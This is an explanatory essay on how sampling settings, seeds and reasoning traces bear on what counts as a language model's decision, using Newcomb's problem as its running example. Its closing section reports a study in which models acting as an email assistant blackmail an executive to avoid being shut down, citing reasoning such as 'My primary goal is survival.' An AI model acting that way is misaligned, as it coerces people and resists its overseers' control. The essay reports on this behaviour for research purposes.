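# Whether a Language Model's Sampling Distribution or Its Individual Samples Make the Decision

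## Background: a model that gives probabilities and a problem about prediction

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. Each time, a neural network assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and a separate random step picks one. Because of that random step, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

Suppose a model receives the same prompt ten times, with the network and settings unchanged. The prompt describes Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an agent may take one box or two after somebody has tried to predict which. In eight runs the model writes some reasoning and takes one box. In the other two it writes different reasoning and takes both. Taking one box and taking two are the standard answers of two rival theories of rational choice, but these results do not clearly show which theory the model follows. The model may have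 settled on one box and made a mistake twice. It may have made ten separate decisions, or in some sense decided to take one box with 80% probability. It is also possible that nothing in the process counts as a decision.

The case is hypothetical, but real models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an August 2026 research note on the effects of reinforcement learning (RL, a training method), includes repeated runs of one question on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The question mentions a survey in which users of the internet forum LessWrong heavily favoured one box, then asks which of the two theories the model agrees with more. Before the extra RL training, 118 of 997 runs (11.8%) favoured the causal theory. These answers are opinions about theories rather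 than choices of boxes, but the structure is the same. Other models in the note were more consistent. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory, a newer rival that also favours one box, as the correct theory in all 100 runs. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) likewise reports that some models behave almost deterministically under certain conditions, even with the random step switched on.

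### From scores to a word

The pieces of text are tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" as a worked example. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With a toy vocabulary of four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" gets 0.33, "your" gets 0.15 and "that" gets 0.08.

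The network's computation for this step ends before a next word is chosen. The sampler, which is code outside the network, then generates a random number. If the number is between 0 and 1, the sampler could choose "all" for anything below 0.44, "the" for anything from 0.44 to 0.77, and so on for the remaining words. The sampler adds the chosen word to the text, the network computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the cycle repeats.

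A chapter of the same textbook, *Large Language Models*, also describes greedy decoding, in which the code always takes the most likely token instead of picking at random, so the same context always yields the same string. Most systems sample instead, usually with a temperature setting that raises or lowers the probability of the most likely tokens.

If the model in the ten runs had to answer with a single token, and the network gave "one" a probability of 0.8 and "two" a probability of 0.2, sampling would produce about eight one-box answers and two two-box answers. Greedy decoding would produce ten one-box answers from the same scores. If the model writes out reasoning first, as most current models do, the sampler also picks every token of the reasoning, and the number 0.8 may not appear at any single place in the network. It is then the total probability of all the possible runs that end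 with one box.

A *draw* is one run of the model on a prompt, including any reasoning it writes and the action it ends in. The *action distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the model takes each action, given a prompt and sampler settings. The probability of taking one box is *p*. Ten draws give only a rough estimate of *p*, since a model with *p* = 0.6 would still give exactly eight one-box draws about one time in eight. In the running example, *p* is 0.8.

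### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right. The agent can no longer affect what the boxes contain.

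| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a moderately good predictor needs no exotic powers, although some philosophers dismiss the story as science fiction. The predictor could sort people into categories and bet that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. The story is even more plausible for a language model, because anyone who has the network can run another copy on the same prompt. DTBench is an existing benchmark for problems of this family. According to Anthropic, its capability questions concern faithful predictions of a model's own behaviour and interactions with near copies.

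### Why the two theories disagree

An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the option that would be the best news about the outcome. An agent following *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the option whose effects it expects to be best. The two theories usually lead to the same choice. Studying for an exam, for example, is good news about the result because it helps bring that result about. The theories differ in Newcomb's problem because taking one box is excellent news about what the opaque box contains but has no effect on its contents.

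Let *R* be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for agents who take one box and agents who take two. EDT weighs each payoff by how likely it is *given the action*:

- one box: *R* × $1,000,000
- two boxes: (1 − *R*) × $1,001,000 + *R* × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value when *R* × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000. This simplifies to *R* > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 95% accuracy, the figure used in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the expected value is 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both.

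The threshold is low because $1,000,000 is so much larger than $1,000. With a prize of *M* in the opaque box and *K* in the transparent one, the threshold is ½ + *K*/(2*M*), so reducing the opaque box's prize to $1,001 raises it to about 0.9995. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test of seven models from early 2026, tried that change. All seven models took one box at the usual stakes, but DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two at the lower stakes. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated an expected payoff of roughly $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, yet Grok still took one box, so the calculation in a transcript doesn't reliably predict the action that follows it.

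EDT's calculation also requires *R* to be the agent's own probability that the forecast is right, given the action and *everything else the agent knows*, as Neal stresses. This condition will matter for agents that act at random. Neal borrows a story about a philosophy student whom the predictor asked only whether she was a philosophy student. She knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. The predictor's 99% record is then no longer evidence about what one-boxing would get her.

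Under CDT, the agent should use the same probability for the million whichever action is under consideration, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Call this probability *q*. One box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two boxes are worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, and *R* does not affect the comparison, so CDT favours two boxes at any accuracy, even 99.99%. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in the opaque one.

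One-boxers reply that people who take one box generally leave with a million and people who take two generally leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the predictor gave the first group a better pair of boxes, which doesn't show that they chose well. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. The theories imply opposite choices whenever *R* is above 0.5005, so the eight draws and the other two cannot both be right under the same theory.

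### Acts, policies and dispositions

A *disposition* is what an agent would do, or how likely it is to do it, in a given kind of situation, even if that situation never arises. For example, a model may be disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem even if nobody ever asks it about the problem. A *pure strategy* is a single action, such as taking one box. A *mixed strategy* is a choice to act at random with stated probabilities, such as rolling a ten-sided die and taking both boxes on a nine or a ten.

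Nozick's version of the problem penalises randomising. Neal finds that restriction unmotivated, but he also observes that participants in the standard problem typically have no reason to randomise, because the usual arguments lead them to prefer either one box or two. Neither theory would therefore ordinarily recommend an eight-to-two split.

A split also doesn't show that anyone adopted a mixed strategy, because a model can have a probability of acting without having chosen it. The Kimi note compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where people play Paper with some frequency but most would struggle to say what that frequency is. The model in the example has a *p* of 0.8, but it may not have chosen that value.

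One can also evaluate either a single *act*, such as taking these boxes now that their contents are fixed, or a *policy*, a rule that settles in advance what the agent will do, or with what probability, whenever this kind of situation comes up. The two evaluations can differ even within one theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist may accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because a disposition acquired early enough influences the forecast, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose. In evaluating the act, the theorist takes the agent's circumstances as given and ignores any earlier failure to prepare.

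Logical decision theories, which were developed largely outside academic philosophy, evaluate the output of an agent's decision algorithm rather than a single act. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, an agent should decide as though it were choosing that output, because both the prediction and the act depend on it. For a language model, the output could be either the probabilities the network computes or the action the sampler selects.

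If each act is judged separately, two of the ten draws are right under CDT and eight are wrong. The reverse holds under EDT if the predictor is decent. If the policy is judged instead, all ten draws get the same grade, because each was sampled with the same *p* of 0.8.

### What might hold the disposition

When someone calls a model a one-boxer, the word could describe several things, one of which is the action distribution. On that reading, the disposition is the 0.8 probability itself, and the draws are evidence about it, as tosses are evidence about a coin's bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It has a model express each choice as a single token, uses the network's scores as the preference, and treats the randomness that temperature adds as decoding noise.

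The decision could instead belong to each run, since each contains its own reasoning and arrives at its own action. On this reading, the ten runs are ten separate choosers, of which eight one-box and two two-box. The network and the sampler would explain how often each choice occurs.

Another candidate is the distribution together with its sampler settings. With greedy decoding, the model in the single-token version of the example always takes one box, even though the network is unchanged. That may be a reason to count the settings as part of the agent, in which case the same network could have different dispositions under different settings.

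The last possibility is that nothing definite has the disposition, and that "one-boxer" is a loose summary of behaviour, useful for some purposes and misleading for others. There is a similar debate about belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do, which was not reliably true of early models. It also grants that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. A sceptic about decision-theoretic dispositions could likewise deny that a model has one, even if it took one box in all ten draws.

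## From scores to one action: temperature, truncation and random seeds

In the running example, *p* is 0.8 at one setting of the sampler. With the same network and prompt, other settings can move *p* anywhere from just above 0.5 to 1 if the model answers with a single token. If the model reasons first, other settings can reverse which action is more common.

### Temperature

The formula that turns the network's scores into probabilities is called softmax. For a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ, at temperature *T*, it is

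P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A score can be negative, but its exponential is always positive. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the ratio between two probabilities. For two tokens *a* and *b*:

P(*a*)/P(*b*) = exp((*z*ₐ − *z*ᵦ)/*T*) = (odds of *a* against *b* at *T* = 1)^(1/*T*)

Temperature therefore raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*T*. In the single-token version of the example, the odds of "one" against "two" are 4 to 1 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 the odds are 4² = 16 to 1, so *p* is 16/17, or about 0.94. At *T* = 2 they are √4 = 2 to 1, and *p* is about 0.67. As *T* approaches 0, the odds grow without limit and *p* approaches 1. Raising *T* further moves *p* towards 0.5 but never below it, so temperature alone can't make "two" the more likely token.

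*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives the example of a customer-service agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Looking up the order has the highest score, and its probability is 0.87 at *T* = 0.5, 0.64 at *T* = 1 and 0.45 at *T* = 2. At *T* = 2, the agent therefore chooses one of the other three actions 55% of the time.

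The formula doesn't work at *T* = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software usually treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to decode greedily. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, this agrees with the formula's limit as *T* approaches zero, except when two tokens tie. A model with *p* = 0.5 would keep that value at every positive temperature, but greedy decoding would break the tie by a fixed rule and give the same answer every time, making the model look as decided as one with *p* = 0.99.

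Experiments on single-token choices fit the formula. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had three open-weight models play a matching game by replying with one letter, at temperatures from 0.25 to 2. Higher temperatures moved the frequency of each choice towards one half. Foster had less control over the study's commercial models, since some of their interfaces accept no temperature setting and the providers don't disclose all their sampler settings. An outsider can estimate *p* for such a model only at the settings the provider has chosen.

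### Truncation

Many systems also discard the less likely tokens before sampling, to keep out a long tail of improbable continuations. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* likeliest tokens. Top-*p* sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list from the top whose total reaches a threshold. It sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. (The *p* in the name is the threshold and has nothing to do with the probability of taking one box.)

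If the threshold is 0.75, the token "one" reaches it alone with a probability of 0.8, so the sampler removes "two" and the model takes one box in every draw. With a threshold of 0.85, the sampler needs both tokens to reach it, so it keeps both and *p* is still 0.8. Temperature can also change which tokens remain if the sampler applies it before truncation, as in Hydari and Iqbal's account. At *T* = 2, the probability of "one" is only 0.67, so the sampler keeps "two" even with a threshold of 0.75.

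Ordinary settings can have this effect. In *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-*p* threshold of 0.95, following the recommendation for the DeepSeek-R1 family. In the single-token case, that temperature would raise *p* from 0.8 to 0.91. It would raise *p* from 0.9 to 0.975, which is above the threshold, so truncation would remove the two-box answer. Sampling at those settings would then never reveal that the network gives two boxes a probability of one in ten at *T* = 1. The two-box answer would also be removed for any other model with *p* above about 0.854 at *T* = 1.

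Some researchers count sampling settings as part of the model. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a model as a family of probability distributions over outputs, and concludes that different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs". *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats truncation as part of the network's computation because it is a fixed operation on the scores.

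### A draw as a fixed function

Computers normally produce the random numbers used in sampling with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence that looks random. Liao and colleagues therefore write a model's response as *f*(*x*, ε), where *x* is the prompt and ε is the seed.

Hydari and Iqbal show why this holds for a whole text. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, they compute the same probabilities for the first token and receive the same random number, so they produce the same token. Both copies then continue from the same text, and their random number generators have advanced by the same amount, so the second token also matches, and so on to the end. The tutorial includes code that demonstrates this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small,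 older model.

A fixed seed determines the draw, so a predictor who knew the seed could work out whether the model would take one box or two. With a different seed, the same model may choose differently. The figure of 0.8 is, in effect, the share of seeds that lead the model to take one box.

The Gumbel-max method is a way of sampling that makes the split between scores and randomness especially clear. The sampler draws a separate random number *g*ᵢ for every token from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)). It adds these numbers to the scores and takes the token with the highest total:

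chosen token = the *i* with the largest *z*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ

This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. In the running example, the odds are 4 to 1, so the score for "one" is ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the score for "two". At *T* = 1, "two" is chosen only if its random number exceeds the other by more than 1.39. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers exceeds *x* with probability 1/(1 + e^*x*), which is 1/5 here. At *T* = 0.5, the required difference doubles to 2.77 and the probability falls to 1/17, which matches the odds formula.

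If the random number for "two" is ahead by exactly 2, the sampler picks two boxes at *T* = 1 but not at *T* = 0.5, so the same network, prompt and random numbers lead to different actions at different temperatures. Much real software works in a similar way. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, implements Gumbel-max.

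### What a run would have done with the same noise

Suppose a model took two boxes in one run, and we want to know what it would have done in that run if the prompt had been slightly different. Running the new prompt doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the random numbers also change. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, avoid this by saving the state of the random number generator at each token and replaying it after an edit.

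In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and the researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. When the model continued from there with new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. When it reused the original random numbers, the story followed the original for several sentences before reaching a different ending, in which the captain regains a lost love instead of losing everything. The researchers also edited single tokens in two models' answers to 2,000 questions, and reusing the random numbers kept the new text closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

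Ravfogel and colleagues extend the method to texts for which nobody recorded the noise. For each token, their algorithm samples random numbers under which that token would have been chosen, then replays those numbers through an altered network. They tried this with a version of GPT2-XL edited, using other researchers' technique, to place the Louvre in Rome. The museum was in Rome in 54.6% of the replayed sentences and still in Paris in 45.4%. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses recovered noise to generate improved versions of student essays that stay close to the originals.

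The method applies directly to the ten draws. Suppose a small change of wording raises *p* from 0.8 to 0.9, again with single-token answers. With the noise held fixed, every run that took one box would still have taken one, and half of the runs that took two would have switched. With new noise, 90% of runs would take one box, whatever the earlier run had done. Holding the noise fixed thus seems to give each draw something like a disposition of its own, because it determines what that particular run would have done under other prompts.

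Beckers objects that this answer depends on the choice of sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues accept the technical point that two samplers can give identical probabilities for every prompt and still differ in what a given run would have produced under a different prompt. In one of Beckers's examples, a system has 1,000 equally likely outputs under each of two prompts, and the first prompt produced output 1. Chatzi and colleagues prefer samplers that keep the original output unless some alternative has become relatively more likely. With such a sampler, the second prompt would certainly have produced output 1 too. Beckers would put the chance at one in a thousand, because the first result gives no information about what the second prompt would produce.

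Using the real sampler's seed doesn't solve the problem. If a system takes its seed from the clock, what it would have said to another question may depend on the day. Beckers proposes treating each token as truly random, so that we can find out what a model might have said to another prompt by running that prompt. This seems right for questions about the model, because someone who asks whether a model takes one box isn't asking about its clock. Fixed noise is still useful for comparing models. With it, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. It gives weaker grounds for attributing a disposition to a single draw, at least if the disposition changes whenever an engineer replaces one correct sampler with another.

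### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

In principle, greedy decoding always gives the same text for the same prompt, but on real servers it often doesn't. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

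The order of additions varies because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the hardware divides up the work. An article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies this as the main cause, since batch size varies with the server's load. A person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sends requests one at a time to rule out the effect of other users, and studies another cause, a server's reuse of stored work from an earlier request with the same beginning. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the type and number of processors and the numerical precision changed the answers of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

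Fixing the seed doesn't remove this variation, because the seed controls only the random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports on thousands of completions generated with fixed seeds through OpenAI's interface. Differences were rare and occurred mostly at a small number of token positions.

Differences this small would not change a greedy single-token answer when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, because the scores are too far apart. They are more likely to change written reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens, including a few that are nearly tied with an alternative. If one of those tokens changes, everything after it can change too. So even at temperature zero, a model's action distribution may contain more than one action.

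Processors and batch sizes also affect sampling at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across both, and finds negligible variation in probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation in those between 0.2 and 0.8. So when the probability is split between answers, *p* can vary even if the network, prompt and settings are fixed.

Engineers can remove the batch effect by rewriting the low-level code so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions, but the new code runs more slowly. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of a whole batch of 11 by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why repeatable output is used mostly for debugging and verification.

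### Token temperature is not action temperature

The odds formula applies to tokens. When the answer is a single token, it also applies to the action, and lowering the temperature always makes the most likely answer more likely. This is no longer true when the model reasons before answering.

In a simplified example, a model begins its reasoning with one of three single-token openings, and the opening fully determines its choice. At *T* = 1, opening A has a probability of 0.4 and leads the model to take two boxes. Openings B and C have probabilities of 0.3 each and lead it to take one box. The model therefore takes one box in 60% of draws at *T* = 1. Under greedy decoding, it starts with A, the most likely opening, and takes two boxes every time. Real reasoning may settle a choice later than the first token, which experiments can test by rerunning a text from different points.

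Somewhere between those temperatures the majority must change. Temperature raises the odds of A against B, which are 4 to 3 at *T* = 1, to the power 1/*T*. If B and C each have a weight of 1, then A has a weight of (4/3)^(1/*T*), and the probability of taking one box is

*p* = 2 / (2 + (4/3)^(1/*T*))

The two actions are equally likely when A weighs as much as B and C together:

(4/3)^(1/*T*) = 2, so *T* = ln(4/3)/ln 2 ≈ 0.415

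The model takes one box in most samples above that temperature and two boxes in most samples below it. The table compares this model with one that also has *p* = 0.6 at *T* = 1 but answers in a single token.

| Temperature | *p*, single-token answer | *p*, three openings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 0.415 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

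The two models' actions would look the same to an evaluator who ran them only at *T* = 1, but opposite to one who used only greedy decoding. A share of one-box answers therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the temperature.

The difference arises because the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that end in it. Temperature changes each token's probability before the token probabilities are combined into run probabilities and added up. Taking one box is the more likely action at *T* = 1, but its probability is split between two openings, each less likely than A. Low temperatures favour the single most likely opening, regardless of how many other openings lead to the same action.

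Truncation can have the same effect. A top-*p* threshold of 0.75 keeps all three openings, because A and B together reach only 0.7. A threshold of 0.65 removes one of the two tied openings and leaves the other with 3/7 of the probability, so the model takes two boxes in 57% of draws even at *T* = 1.

Foster's temperature results don't show whether real models behave like this, because the study varied temperature only when the models answered immediately. It ran the open-weight models at *T* = 1 whenever they reasoned first.

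Sampling and greedy decoding can differ much more than in the three-opening case. If *k* equally likely openings lead to one box, and a single opening *r* times as likely as each of them leads to two, the majority switches from two boxes to one as *T* rises past ln *r*/ln *k*. With ten one-box openings at 0.09 each and one two-box opening at 0.10, the model would take one box in 90% of draws at *T* = 1, and in most draws at any temperature above about 0.05. Greedy decoding would still take two boxes every time, because it picks the 0.10 opening.

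## Where in the reasoning a choice is settled

In the three-openings example, the first token settles the action, but longer reasoning may settle it later. To find out where, a researcher can stop a run partway, keep the text so far and let the model finish it many times with new random numbers.

Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that a run ends with the model taking one box, given its text up to step *t* and with the rest sampled at the same settings. A step can be a token or a sentence. Before the model has written anything, *q*(0) equals *p*, which is 0.8 in the running example. After the model has acted, *q* is 1 if it took one box and 0 if it took both.

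### How the probability moves

Suppose the next token could be any *w*, with probability P(*w*), and let *q*_w be the chance of one box once *w* is in the text. Every way of finishing the run passes through exactly one next token, so

*q*(*t*) = Σ_w P(*w*) × *q*_w

The right-hand side is the expected value of *q*(*t* + 1), so the next step does not change *q* on average. If a likely token would raise *q* a little, some less likely token must lower it by more. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

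A second result follows from the first. When the expected next value equals the present one, the expected square grows by exactly the expected squared jump:

E[*q*(*t* + 1)²] − *q*(*t*)² = E[(*q*(*t* + 1) − *q*(*t*))²]

Adding this up over all the steps of a run leaves only the two ends on the left: the expected square of the final value, minus *p*². The final value is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its expected value is *p*. Therefore

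expected sum of squared jumps = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the same result to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. In its example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the chance of two heads. The chance starts at 1/4, moves to 1/2 or 0 after the first toss, and ends at 1 or 0. The squared changes add up to 5/16 on average if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails. The average of these is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

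In the running example, the total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and each step of the reasoning accounts for a share of it. If the model answers in a single token, that token accounts for all of it. In an invented intermediate case, the model's first sentence compares the expected payoffs in 80% of runs, and *q* rises to 0.95. In the other 20%, the first sentence states that the boxes' contents are already fixed, and *q* falls to 0.20. The average *q* is still 0.80. The expected squared jump is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.09, so the first sentence accounts for 56% of the randomness in the choice. Later steps account for the remaining 0.07.

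Here is one invented run that begins with the rarer sentence.

| Latest step | *q* | Jump | Squared jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | 0.80 | | |
| "The contents of the boxes are already fixed." | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.360 |
| "But the predictor is nearly always right." | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.090 |
| "Either way, the second box adds $1,000." | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.203 |
| "So I'll take both." | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.003 |

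The last sentence states the decision but barely changes *q*. The squared jumps in this run add up to about 0.66, four times the average, while those in a run that went from 0.80 to 0.95 and then to 1 would total only 0.025. The formula holds for the average over all runs, so a single run isn't enough to apportion the randomness.

### Rerunning and forced answers

Earlier researchers often interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once, which needs less computation. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thought Anchors* that this can mislead, because a model may reliably perform a calculation it needs for the right answer, but only late in the reasoning. Answers forced before then will be wrong, even though the outcome was never in much doubt. For example, if a model will reliably multiply two numbers correctly, *q* is near 1 from the first token, even though the model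 can't state the product yet.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the methods on ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 25% to 75% of the time. Forced answers changed most after sentences containing calculations. When they reran the model 100 times from each sentence, the most influential sentences were those in which it made a plan, or expressed doubt and turned back.

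Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find where three models settled on solutions to mathematics, logic and science problems. A single sentence usually produced most of the shift to the final answer. In gemma-4-26B that sentence came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The later text often included rechecking and hedging, which had little effect on the answer. Forced answers show when a model could give its final answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this point from when the answer has become stable. Neither point is quite what *q*(*t*) measures, because *q*(*t*) requires letting the model continue reasoning.

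Reruns measure *q*(*t*) directly but with noise. With 100 reruns at *q* = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin warn that large measurement errors inflate the sum of squared changes. The inflation can be severe in long reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences, and if *q* stayed near 0.5 throughout a trace of that length, noise would add about 0.7 to a sum whose true expected value can't exceed 0.25. Anyone apportioning the randomness this way would have to subtract the noise first.

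### Tokens at which outcomes fork

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, proposed that some individual tokens change the outcome drastically, and called them forking tokens. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to a question. At each token position in that response, they tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 completions from each.

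In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Other abrupt changes came at tokens with no obvious connection to the answer, including an opening parenthesis in an arithmetic problem. Using a statistical test, the researchers found at least one abrupt change in 63% of problems that involved joining the last letters of names, 43% of general-knowledge questions and none of the coin-flip puzzles.

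*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from a small Llama model. In one, the model left the birthday host out of its count when it continued "There are 4 friends" with a comma, but counted everyone when it continued with "invited". *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows that opening words can matter too. Starting with "Okay" instead of the model's default opening made the model more likely to backtrack and raised performance on some arithmetic problems by up to 60%.

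Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, while a language model may decide what to say as it goes. They make a possible exception for models with a hidden chain of thought, which GPT-3.5 lacked. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, studied four models that reason before answering. They sampled ten responses to each prompt in six tests of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and test, 23% to 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. The true share of prompts where both outcomes are possible must be higher, because a model with a 95% chance of one outcome will produce it in all ten samples 60% of the time.

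Kortukov and colleagues then reran each response ten times from the end of every sentence, which estimates *q*(*t*) directly. In their example, a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to" led to compliance in seven of ten reruns, against four of ten for one beginning "Alright, so I need to". Chance could easily produce that difference. Their probes, simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity, provide better evidence. They predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy from the activity after a sentence. The network's state therefore carries information about *q*(*t*) before the text reveals the choice.

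### Choices settled before the reasoning

Some choices seem to be settled before the model writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether two models would call a software tool, using only the network's activity just before the first reasoning token. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probes ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time. Shifting that activity toward or away from the direction associated with tool calls reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. After a reversal, the written reasoning often justified the new action.

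These results show that the prompt largely determines the action in most cases, but not that it determines every draw. Before the first token is sampled, the network's activity depends only on the prompt, apart from rounding, so it is the same in all ten runs of the running example. A probe of this activity could reveal that *p* is 0.8, but not which two runs will take both boxes.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, examined refusals in four models. They cut the reasoning at various points, sampled eight responses from each cut and calculated the average of 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of refusal. This measure is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. It was below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning. The expected sum of squared later changes in *q* equals *q*(1 − *q*), so that sum averaged less than 0.05 from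 then on. The low figure partly reflects prompts that the models would nearly always refuse or nearly always answer. The responses may also be closer to answers forced at the cut than to full reruns of the remaining reasoning, since the researchers treat a cut at zero as the setting without thinking.

Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the written reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. About three quarters of these switches came when one outcome already had a probability of at least 95%. The written reasoning can therefore read like a close decision even when the outcome is nearly certain.

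### The blackmail study

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses reruns to study a case in which a model's stated motive seems to explain its action. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Emails in the inbox show that an executive named Kyle will wipe Alex at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

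The researchers tested two Qwen models, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-*p* of 0.95, and collected 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail. They reran each trace 100 times for each of its sentences, and another language model classified each result as one of six outcomes, ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

One study measured a sentence's importance by comparing the outcomes of runs that contained it with those of runs in which the model wrote something different at that point. The difference was calculated as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

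Removing one sentence may not remove the idea it expresses, because the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues resampled from the sentence and searched the new text for anything close in meaning. If they found a match, they resampled from there, and they repeated this until the idea no longer appeared. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated the sentence's importance using only runs in which the idea never returned.

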